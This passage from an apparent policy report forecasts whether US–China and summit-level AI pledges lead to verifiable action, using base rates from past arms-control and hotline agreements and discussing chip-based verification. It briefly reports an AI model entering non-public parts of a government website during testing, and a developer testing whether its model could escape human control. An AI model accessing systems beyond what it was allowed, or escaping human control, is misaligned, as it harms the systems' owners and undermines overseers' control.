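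### New leaders and bad relations

A promise between leaders might not survive a change of leader. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004) found that trade between pairs of countries stayed fairly steady when a democracy changed leaders but fell after a change in an autocracy, where leaders depend on a small group of supporters. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that new leaders are more likely to change foreign policy if they are supported by different groups in society than their predecessors were, but that democratic rules limit the change.

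In theory, cooperation might depend on one leader. In the model in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, when a leader cheats, foreign governments refuse to cooperate with the country until that leader is gone. This gives citizens a reason to remove the leader, if doing so isn't too hard. Where it is, the breakdown may last as long as the leader stays in power.

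None of this work measures whether a new leader carries out a predecessor's promises on technology, so it supports only a modest adjustment. American climate policy is a clear exception to the idea that democracies are steady, since Trump has twice taken the country out of the Paris Agreement. There is hardly any recent evidence for China because Xi has led the country since 2012. A promise that takes months to carry out is much less exposed to a change of leader than one that takes ten years.

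Rivals have signed agreements in both tense and calm periods, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, so bad relations are a weaker reason for pessimism about signing than they seem. Even cheating need not end cooperation. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, but the treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty before they had settled the dispute. Promises to keep talking are easier to break. China cancelled military and climate talks with the United States over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

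### Comparing the coded promises

The table below compares the coded cases by feature, using scores at five years. The first five rows cover all or some of the 20 statements of intent that have an action score, and the last row covers the 13 signed texts.

| Feature | Outcome | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or fixed term for the promised act | Verified action | 4 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
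| High cost to the promiser | Verified action | 1 of 6 | 10 of 14 |
| Both leaders in office two years later | Verified action | 7 of 11 | 4 of 7 |
| Existing agencies able to run it (communication links only) | Verified action | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Agreed checks, or an act both sides can see | Action | 11 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| Approval needed after signing (signed texts) | Instrument | 6 of 11 | 2 of 2 |

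The row on checks counts action whether or not it was verified, because action on a promise without any check can't count as verified by definition. The row on leaders leaves out the two G20 pledges, which had too many signatories, and counts the 2025 export suspensions as surviving because Trump and Xi stayed in office throughout. Few summit texts clearly name the agency that has to act, so the row on agencies covers only the five communication links. The four that opened relied on existing offices, while the Data Exchange Center needed a new joint organisation. This difference is consistent with the project's history, but one failure isn't enough to establish a general rule.

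Governments carried out costly promises much less often than other promises. The six costly ones are North Korea's promise on nuclear weapons, two promises against commercial hacking, the G20's promise on fuel subsidies, the US-China promise on HFCs, and Argentina and Brazil's decision to open their nuclear plants to each other. A coder who already knows that a government broke a promise may be too quick to call that promise costly. If the two export suspensions of 2025 also count as costly, because each side gave up a bargaining tool, then governments carried out 3 of 8 costly promises and 8 of 12 others.

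Whether both leaders stayed in office made almost no difference to implementation. Some promises were carried out before either leader left, such as the defence hotline that Bush and Hu agreed on in 2007.

The five promises with deadlines had a good implementation record, but they were also easy to carry out. They include three one-off changes to export rules and an extension of existing research. Studies of G7 and G20 promises found lower compliance when there was a deadline. Because the two sources conflict, it is safer not to adjust for deadlines.

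Cost and checking overlap even more:

| | Agreed checks or visible act | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **High cost** | 1 of 1 led to action | 0 of 5 |
| **Low cost** | 10 of 11 | 3 of 3 |

Of the promises without checks, only the nuclear withdrawals of 1991–92 and the two detargeting pledges required little sacrifice, and the scores for detargeting rely on the governments' own word. Just one promise that required a large sacrifice had agreed checks, so these cases can't show whether governments broke the other five because of the sacrifice, because nobody could check, or both. If the model is right, the two features often go together, since a government that is tempted to cheat needs closer watching.

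### Adjusting by odds

A forecaster can use a feature like these by working with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30% chance is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of successful promises with the feature / share of failed promises with the feature.

A ratio above 1 raises the forecast and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If costly promises are half as common among successes as among failures, the ratio is 0.5. The odds then fall from 0.43 to 0.21, which is a probability of about 18% (the odds divided by one plus the odds).

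The ratios from the coded cases are very unstable. Of the 11 statements that led to verified action, one was coded as costly, compared with five of the nine that did not, for a ratio of 0.16. Reclassifying the two export suspensions as costly raises the ratio to 0.49. With so few cases, a ratio near 0.5 is a more cautious choice for a costly promise, and it would lower a starting rate of 45% to 29%.

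Multiplying several ratios is correct only if each feature adds new information. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 successful promises were costly, compared with 80 of every 100 failed ones, and the same numbers lacked checks. Each feature has a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, which lowers a 30% starting rate to 10%.

But suppose that 32 of the successes and 72 of the failures were both costly and unchecked. The ratio for the pair is then 32/72, or 0.44, and the forecast should be 16%. Learning that a costly promise also lacks checks changes the forecast little, because costly promises usually lack them. A forecast of 10% would count much of the same evidence twice. A forecaster could make a similar mistake with SALT I, where better satellites and more distinctive silos both helped by making Soviet missiles easier to count.

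The choice of reference class can also lead a forecaster to count the same factor twice. The rate for promises about military and intelligence conduct already reflects missing checks, so a forecaster who starts from that rate should not lower the estimate again because a new promise has no checks.

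## What followed AI statements by leaders since 2023

Leaders of rival powers have been making promises about AI since November 2023, so forecasters don't have to rely entirely on agreements about missiles and hotlines. American and Chinese presidents have reportedly made six such promises to each other, but only two are old enough to score at two years. The two governments held the talks promised in 2023, but no outsider can check whether they have kept the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons.

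| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Address AI risks through government talks | Set up a government dialogue on AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No formal announcement at first; officials said talks would begin | Hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue, with an exchange by November, and an incident channel | AI dialogue, with an exchange in November, and an incident channel |
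| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

### One meeting in Geneva

At Woodside on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. This was the first formal meeting on AI between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

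The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, and each side published its own account. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" but complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included specialists in AI safety. China's team came mainly from the Foreign Ministry's North America department, supported by technical agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

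The promise passes the two-year follow-up test because the talks took place. A stricter coder could object that China described the promise as setting up a dialogue, which suggests more than one meeting. The two governments later agreed to a second session but had not held it when Biden left office in January 2025. The Trump administration then showed little interest in reviving the talks and concentrated on chips and computing power. By the two-year mark, officials had not met for 18 months.

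### Lima: who decides on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting while both were presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House said they had affirmed the need to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and China's official summary included the same affirmation. The pledge therefore satisfies the rule that both governments must confirm a promise in their own names.

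It is less clear whether the statement belongs in the main count. Affirming a need is weaker than promising to act, but the sentence describes how each country should run its nuclear forces, and launch officers would know if a machine had taken over the decision. The table at the end of this section includes the statement with a question mark.

The pledge probably changed very little. American policy since 2022 had already required a human to take part in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge's wording would also allow an AI system to analyse radar data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a launch within minutes, because a president who approved the recommendation would still have made the decision.

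China's agreement was more surprising. Two months earlier, at a conference on military AI in Seoul, China had declined to join about 60 countries in endorsing a document with similar language on nuclear weapons. Beijing may have objected to other parts of that document, or may have preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington.

The Lima pledge gets the same scores as the detargeting promises. Action is a disputed "yes" at two years, since both governments affirmed the principle and there is no public evidence that either has broken it. Verification is "no" because they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

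### The talks restart under trade officials

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A few days after the summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

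Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he wanted guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other". A forecaster reading those interviews in May could have argued either way about whether the talks would happen.

The talks took place about four months later. On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. Xinhua's report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the wider economic consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since diplomats had met in Geneva 28 months earlier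 for the two governments' only previous session. In effect, the governments had started again with different ministries in charge.

Putting AI talks under trade officials means nobody has to create a new forum or choose new delegation leaders, because Bessent and He already meet often. But it also ties the talks to the trade truce, which expires in January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for AI would be the same people fighting over tariffs.

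### September: a dialogue and an incident channel

At the Manhattan meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. The presidents agreed to the idea within a week, so quickly that *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet that same Friday, 25 September.

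ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the main sentences from both governments, which match closely enough to suggest officials agreed on the wording. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026". On an ordinary reading, any session in November would satisfy both.

The September session took place before the presidents made this promise, so it fulfils only the promise of May. The Washington agreement has to be judged by what the two governments did afterwards.

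Three days after the White House announcement, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump had said during the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The agreement fits that position, since neither a meeting nor a warning line limits what American companies may build.

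### Did the November exchange take place?

There was no public sign of a separate session by 5 December 2026. The governments still had not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Both governments may have treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange. A week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told an audience in New York that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention those subjects. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but a few minutes in a meeting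 that also covered Taiwan, trade and drugs would be a poor substitute for a working session.

The separate session was most likely delayed. Officials could also have met without announcing it, but that seems less likely because China's commerce ministry announced the September session within four days, and both governments had reasons to publicise another one.

Under the coding rules, the dialogue has not yet failed, because the two governments have until September 2028 to hold the promised talks. If the November date counted as a separate promise, a coder would have to mark it "unclear" for now. A session in December or January would show that the delay was minor. Meeting on time would have revealed little about the dialogue's prospects anyway, since the dialogue that Obama and Xi promised in 2015 met on time and then lapsed two years later.

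### A channel without public rules

Ten weeks after the Washington summit, it was not publicly known who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger a warning or how the recipient should respond. There were no reports of test messages either. The 1963 hotline was already working at this stage, but its founding agreement included technical details, while Trump and Xi agreed only that a channel should exist.

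The lack of a threshold is the hardest of these gaps to fill. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described a direct way for each government to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described warnings about AI incidents that threaten national security. These descriptions only partly overlap. If a Chinese criminal group used an American model to attack a power grid, the attack would threaten national security, but it isn't obvious which government would have to warn the other, or whether the attack would count as an incident involving the model.

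One case shows why the definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, American officials might have regarded the incident as a minor testing accident, and Chinese officials as an American intrusion.

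Christopher LaRoche argued similarly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could slow even that.

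Washington's term for the technology, "super intelligence," could also lead to disagreement about what the promise covers. If either side later reads the term as covering only the most advanced systems, only one government's version of the promise would cover an accident involving an ordinary drone or trading program.

The channel could still work. Negotiators can settle staffing and thresholds later, and they may have made progress in private. But the public record shows only that the governments agree they want a channel, and neither has shown that one exists.

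### Shenzhen: a pledge with one source

There is no public joint text of the pledge that Bessent reported after Shenzhen, and China's account of the meeting does not contain it. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The passage does not mention armed forces. It also reports only what Xi said the two countries should do, whereas elsewhere the same account says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

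Xi's words weren't new, either. The title of an article by Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, indicates that he had used nearly the same phrase in Washington in September. That makes it hard to read his words as confirming something the presidents decided two months later.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but gave no details. It also said that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi without going into a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised the contrast between the two leaders and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Both accounts can be right, since a president can oppose regulating companies and still want a human to approve military attacks.

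Bessent did not say which military actions count as major. The agreement he described also includes other safeguards, according to AsiaOne, but he did not name them.

Under the confirmation rule, China has until 19 February 2027 to affirm the Shenzhen pledge. Until then, the pledge is a near-class case. If China repeats only Xi's general phrase about keeping AI "under human control", the pledge will stay out of the main count, because that phrase could describe almost any system with an off switch.

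Recent behaviour by the United States and China gives some reason for doubt. In February 2026, at a conference in A Coruña, Spain, 35 countries backed a non-binding declaration on military AI that stressed human responsibility for weapons, but both powers declined to sign. They may find a promise to each other more acceptable than a multilateral text, as China apparently did in 2024, but neither has yet put the wider pledge in writing.

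### What Miami could add

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and meet him there, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. Both governments had said in September that the leaders planned to meet there, but RIA Novosti, a Russian news agency, attributed the latest confirmation only to Trump.

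AI does not seem to be a priority for the meeting. Reuters, in the article carried by AsiaOne, expected the presidents to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. The G20 programme may offer little help. Sources told the South China Morning Post in July that Washington had cut back the agenda, leaving the summit mainly as a setting for a Trump–Xi meeting (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

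A shared sentence on military AI would confirm the Shenzhen pledge well before the deadline. The presidents could also announce a date for the missing exchange or name the offices that will run the incident channel. Another general statement about safety would not change any score.

### Four summits, four groups of signatories

Governments have also made promises about AI at a series of international summits. The count includes almost none of these statements because the leaders of rival powers have never all signed one in person.

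| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations at first | Signed | Signed |

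Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the Bletchley summit, but the United States sent its vice-president and China a vice-minister of science. The promises made there are therefore close to, but not strictly, agreements between the leaders of rival powers. In their declaration, the governments warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models and resolved to meet again in 2024, which they did in Seoul that May.

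They also backed a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared days before the Seoul summit, the full version in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The panel advising on the first edition had nominees from about 30 countries, including the United States and China. This is the clearest case of a multilateral AI promise leading to something anyone can check. The promise was also easy to keep, because Britain provided the staff, each summit set a deadline, and no government had to change how it builds or uses AI.

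The Bletchley governments also promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on AI safety, a promise that is much harder to score. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes at about the same time, and other countries followed. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes. Officials from the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and the members have kept working together on testing methods. China is not a member, so the network satisfies the Seoul promise better than the Bletchley one.

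The Seoul leaders were all allies or partners of the United States, so their promise is a near-class case for a different reason, the absence of rivals. Even so, allies with similar new agencies needed six months to hold a meeting, about as long as the United States and China took to meet in Geneva. The institutes outlasted a change of American president, although the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its own, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute.

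Ministers in Seoul were more ambitious than the leaders. Representatives of 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. Ministers made this promise and the main rivals did not join, so it is outside even the near-class. But it is a useful warning about the incident channel, because governments that trusted each other could not agree on a definition of severe risk in nine months.

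In Paris the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China and India, which are rivals, both signed, though China sent a vice-premier in Xi's place. The signatories welcomed an observatory to track AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency opened two months later. They also noted the launch of a foundation for AI projects in the public interest. The organisers had largely prepared both before anyone signed, so these were announcements more than promises.

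In February 2026, the United States, China and Britain again signed the same statement, this time in New Delhi. Its signatories mostly took note of voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of useful applications. Signing did not require a government to do anything. It is too early to score whether the statement has been carried out, and some of the text will probably never qualify for scoring.

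The four summits suggest a trade-off between who signs and what they promise. The two texts that both Washington and Beijing signed committed them mainly to studying and discussing AI. The more practical work on testing came from a smaller group that left China out. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, since a text that requires little is easier to sign, but four cases are too few to be confident about it.

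### Companies' promises are a separate matter

Companies have made some of the most specific promises at these summits. News reports often credit these promises to the summit as a whole, but a count of what governments do should leave them out.

In Seoul, 16 companies promised that before the Paris summit they would each publish a framework for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. The companies were supposed to define in these frameworks the point at which a risk would be intolerable, and they promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

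About ten of the 16 had published something when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. Several did so in the final week, and Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not published. The approaching summit evidently helped, as another had with China's missile export rules in 2002.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company has kept the promise behind it, because each company chooses its own threshold, runs most of the tests itself and may revise the framework later. Outsiders can't say that a company should have stopped unless they know its model crossed the threshold. The number of published frameworks is therefore not proof that AI summits restrain dangerous systems.

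Governments and companies also made one joint promise at Bletchley, where a group of countries that did not include China agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. American and British institutes later tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. These tests followed through on the promise, but they involved friendly governments and firms that mostly wanted to cooperate, so they offer little evidence of whether China and the United States would give each other's experts access to their best systems.

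### Coded AI promises

Two AI promises in the main count, both between the United States and China, are now at least two years old. Adding them to the earlier cases would raise the two-year follow-up rate for statements of intent from 8 of 11 to 9 of 12. The rate of verified action would fall from 12 of 20 to 12 of 21, because the Lima pledge has no agreed way to verify it. The five-year rates would not change, because the older promise, made at Woodside, won't reach five years until November 2028.

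The 2026 promises are also far from independent of one another. The September promise on talks concerns much the same dialogue as the May promise, but adds a date. The same officials are responsible for both the dialogue and the incident channel.

E again means too early to score, even where the last column records some progress.

| Promise | Count | Follow-up | Instrument | Action | Verification | Position on 5 December 2026 |
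|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China: government talks on AI (Woodside, 2023) | Main | Y, E | – | – | Y, E | One session in 2024, then a 28-month gap |
| US and China: human control of nuclear decisions (Lima, 2024) | Main? | – | – | Y?, E | N, E | Nobody outside can tell |
| US and China: government talks on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Main | E, E | – | – | E, E | First session in September 2026 |
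| US and China: AI dialogue, with an exchange by November (Washington, September 2026) | Main | E, E | – | – | E, E | No public sign of a separate session |
| US and China: incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Main | – | E, E | E, E | E, E | No public staffing, threshold or test |
| US and China: human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Near-class | – | – | E, E | E, E | China has not confirmed it |
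| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 (2023) | Near-class | Y, E | – | – | Y, E | Met in Seoul in May 2024 |
| Bletchley: scientific report on advanced AI (2023) | Near-class | – | – | Y, E | Y, E | Second edition in February 2026 |
| Seoul: network of safety institutes (2024) | Near-class | – | Y, E | Y, E | Y, E | First met in November 2024; China is not a member |
| Paris: observatory on AI's energy use (2025) | Near-class | – | E, E | E, E | E, E | Opened in April 2025 |
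| New Delhi: voluntary projects on access to AI (2026) | Near-class? | – | E, E | E, E | E, E | Few obligations that anyone could check |

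## Forecasting verifiable action on AI

Most of the AI promises made in 2026 are too recent to score, but the older cases support rough forecasts of what will follow. The five forecasts below are this report's own estimates as of 5 December 2026.

| Question | Starting class | Starting record | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another US–China session on AI by June 2027 | Promises to hold talks | 9 of 12 | 80% | 65–90% |
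| Public confirmation that the incident channel works by the end of 2027 | Communication channels | 4 of 6 | 50% | 35–65% |
| A joint US–China text with a specific AI obligation by the end of 2028 | Texts that came out of promised talks | 2 of 12 | 30% | 15–45% |
| A US–China AI obligation checked by agreed means by the end of 2030 | Statements restricting or opening up security forces | 1 of 7 | 6% | 2–12% |
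| A multilateral AI obligation checked in the same way by the end of 2030 | Arms control agreements | 12 of 48 | 2% | Under 1% to 5% |

The ranges are not statistical intervals. They cover the answers that forecasters could reasonably reach from the same record if they weighed it differently.

For every question, an event counts only if it happens after 5 December 2026 and by the end of the month named. Evidence can come from either government or from two established news organisations. It may appear up to 90 days after the deadline, except for the second question, which is about public confirmation. If the answer is still unclear by then, it counts as no.

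The first three forecasts use the same method. Each starts with the small-sample average, which turns nine successes in 12 cases into 73%. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each way the AI case differs from the reference class. These ratios are judgements, because there are too few cases to measure them.

### Another session by June 2027

The answer is yes if officials from both governments meet, in person or by video, and at least one government publicly describes the session as an exchange on AI without the other denying it. A session held during a round of trade talks counts, but a trade meeting at which someone merely brings up AI does not, nor does a conversation between the two presidents.

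The rule has to allow for trade talks because the September session was part of them. China's commerce ministry said further contacts would go through the same mechanism, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

Twelve of the coded promises to hold talks are at least two years old, and nine of those led to talks within two years. All nine sets of talks began within about nine months of the promise. That is also the time between the September summit and the end of June, so the shorter window does not lower the rate. At least seven of the nine met a second time within nine months of the first meeting, but the AI dialogue of 2024 did not.

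Two adjustments pull in opposite directions:

- Scott Bessent and Vice-premier He Lifeng have to meet anyway, because the trade truce expires on 10 January. This doubles the odds.
- The exchange promised for November apparently did not take place. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote on 1 December that AI safety talks "were supposed to take place" alongside the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's official account gave the subject one line. This multiplies the odds by 0.7.

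Together they raise the estimate from 73% to 79%. The main risk is a trade fight. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after the summit. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the latest American chip restrictions, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

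### A working incident channel by the end of 2027

The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2027, either government says publicly that the channel is operating, or that the two sides have exchanged a test or real message, and the other does not deny it. Restating the agreement to set up a channel is not enough. An existing line, such as the one between the defence ministries, counts once either government says that it now handles AI incidents.

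Four of the six comparable channels in the main count opened within 15 months of the leaders' promise, about as long as the AI channel has to open. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers took 28 months, and the Joint Data Exchange Center never opened. Adjusted for the small sample, the on-time rate is 64%.

The biggest difference from the earlier channels is that nobody has publicly defined an AI incident. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a commentator linked to China's state broadcaster, lists what the two sides have yet to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government doesn't report. People involved on the Chinese side told the commentator that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. If the November session was delayed, this work probably was too. That multiplies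 the odds by 0.6. A further factor of 0.9 allows for lines that leaders announced and historians forgot, which brings the probability to 49%.

An AI channel could open without defining when it should be used, since the 1963 hotline specified only a "time of emergency". But the hotline's users were two leaders who could recognise an emergency themselves. The AI channel may depend on a company telling its government about a strange event in a data centre, and on an official deciding within hours to tell a rival government.

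### A joint text by the end of 2028

Here the two governments have to issue a single text, or each publish the same words, containing at least one obligation about AI. The obligation has to name a specific act, so that an outsider could later tell whether it was done. A duty to report a defined kind of incident within 24 hours would count, but a promise to talk or a statement that humans should stay in control would not. Ministers may sign the text, and it need not be legally binding.

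Only two of the same 12 sets of talks produced a written text with specific terms within 27 months, the time between the September summit and the deadline. These were the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions and the 2015 guidelines for helping each other's cybercrime investigations, which a strict coder might not count. The small-sample average is 19%.

The incident channel has better odds than that record because channels usually need written procedures. Washington and Moscow signed agreements on the Risk Reduction Centers and the Data Exchange Center, and Washington and Beijing signed agreements on their presidential and defence lines, all within two years of the leaders' first promise. This multiplies the odds by 2.5. But the governments could keep the procedures private or leave them vague, which multiplies the odds by 0.7. The resulting probability is 29%.

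In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and makes the more ambitious proposal that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A shared minimum for testing before release would easily qualify as verifiable action, but it would require Donald Trump to accept a rule for American companies, which he has been reluctant to do.

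The deadline falls three weeks before Trump's term ends, so a change of American president is unlikely to affect this question, though it matters a good deal for the two that run to 2030.

### What inspectors could check

Those two questions depend partly on whether AI can be checked. Researchers have proposed many methods, most of which rely on computer chips. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and chips, unlike software, are physical objects that someone can count.

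If two governments agreed to a hypothetical limit of 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for training any model, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, would reach it in about 290 days. Each chip delivers about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training. The data centre would draw around 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment and power lines would be visible from space. A government cheating with only 1,000 hidden chips would need 79 years. Newer chips are several times faster, which shortens these times but doesn't change the conclusion that any secret training run has to be small or very slow if inspectors can account for nearly all the chips.

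| Method | What it could confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and data centres, compared with satellite images and power use | Large sites exist where a government says they do | Smuggled chips and small undeclared sites |
| Inspections | The number and type of chips at a site | Inspectors also learn about its security, suppliers and customers |
| Records of computing use | Whether a group of chips took part in a forbidden training run | The recording system has to resist tampering by a state |
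| Shared model tests | What a particular model can do | Says nothing about models that a developer holds back |

Records of computing use are the most technical of these. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each fingerprint came from. The sample can be fairly small. If a cheat uses 1% of the declared chips for a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

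1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is 95% for 300 chips. The sample can't include chips that nobody declared, however, so this method only works alongside a reliable count.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is the most thorough recent assessment of how ready governments are to verify such agreements. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

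Shared model tests need less new equipment, and China has recently become better prepared for them. Tencent published an 81-page safety report with its Hy4 model, including independent evaluations of extreme risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Such reports are still rare. Developers published one with only 3.6% of the 857 model releases in an analysis covering 2021 to mid-September 2026.

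Outside tests arranged by a company, though, are much easier to accept than tests by a rival government. A government that hands over its best model for testing might be giving it away, and a government that receives test results can't be sure they describe the model its rival actually uses. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods avoids both problems, but only because neither side would check the other.

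Checking chips can create distrust too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown features. Nvidia said they did not. American politicians had been calling for location tracking to catch chip smugglers, so Beijing had reason to see a monitoring device as a way to enforce export controls. A device that both sides designed and examined might be more acceptable, but engineers would still have to build it.

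### Why a human-control pledge is harder

A limit on training runs has physical effects that last for months. Whether a human decided on a strike, however, may depend on a few seconds inside a command centre whose building, computers and electricity use are the same either way.

It is also unclear what inspectors should look for. A log would show a human approval whether an officer studied one proposed target for an hour or had 20 seconds to approve a list of 50, though only the first officer is clearly making a decision. To tell these cases apart, an inspector would need to know how long officers took, what they saw, and how often they rejected the machine's advice. An enemy could use those same records to learn how fast a military can react and where its system makes mistakes.

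Governments could check some weaker versions of the pledge. They could publish the rules that require human approval, name the rank of the officer responsible, or invite observers to an exercise. Publishing a specific rule in a joint text would be enough for a yes on the third question. These steps would give some evidence of intent, but none would show what happens in a real attack. The human-control pledge therefore adds very little to the chance of verified action by 2030.

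### A checked US–China obligation by the end of 2030

The fourth question resolves yes only if the United States or China accepts a specific obligation to the other about how it builds, tests, supplies or uses AI. The two sides must also agree in advance how to check compliance, and someone must carry out at least one check without reporting a serious breach. Tests of the incident channel don't count, because the second question already covers them. A declaration counts only if the other side or a third party compares it with independent evidence.

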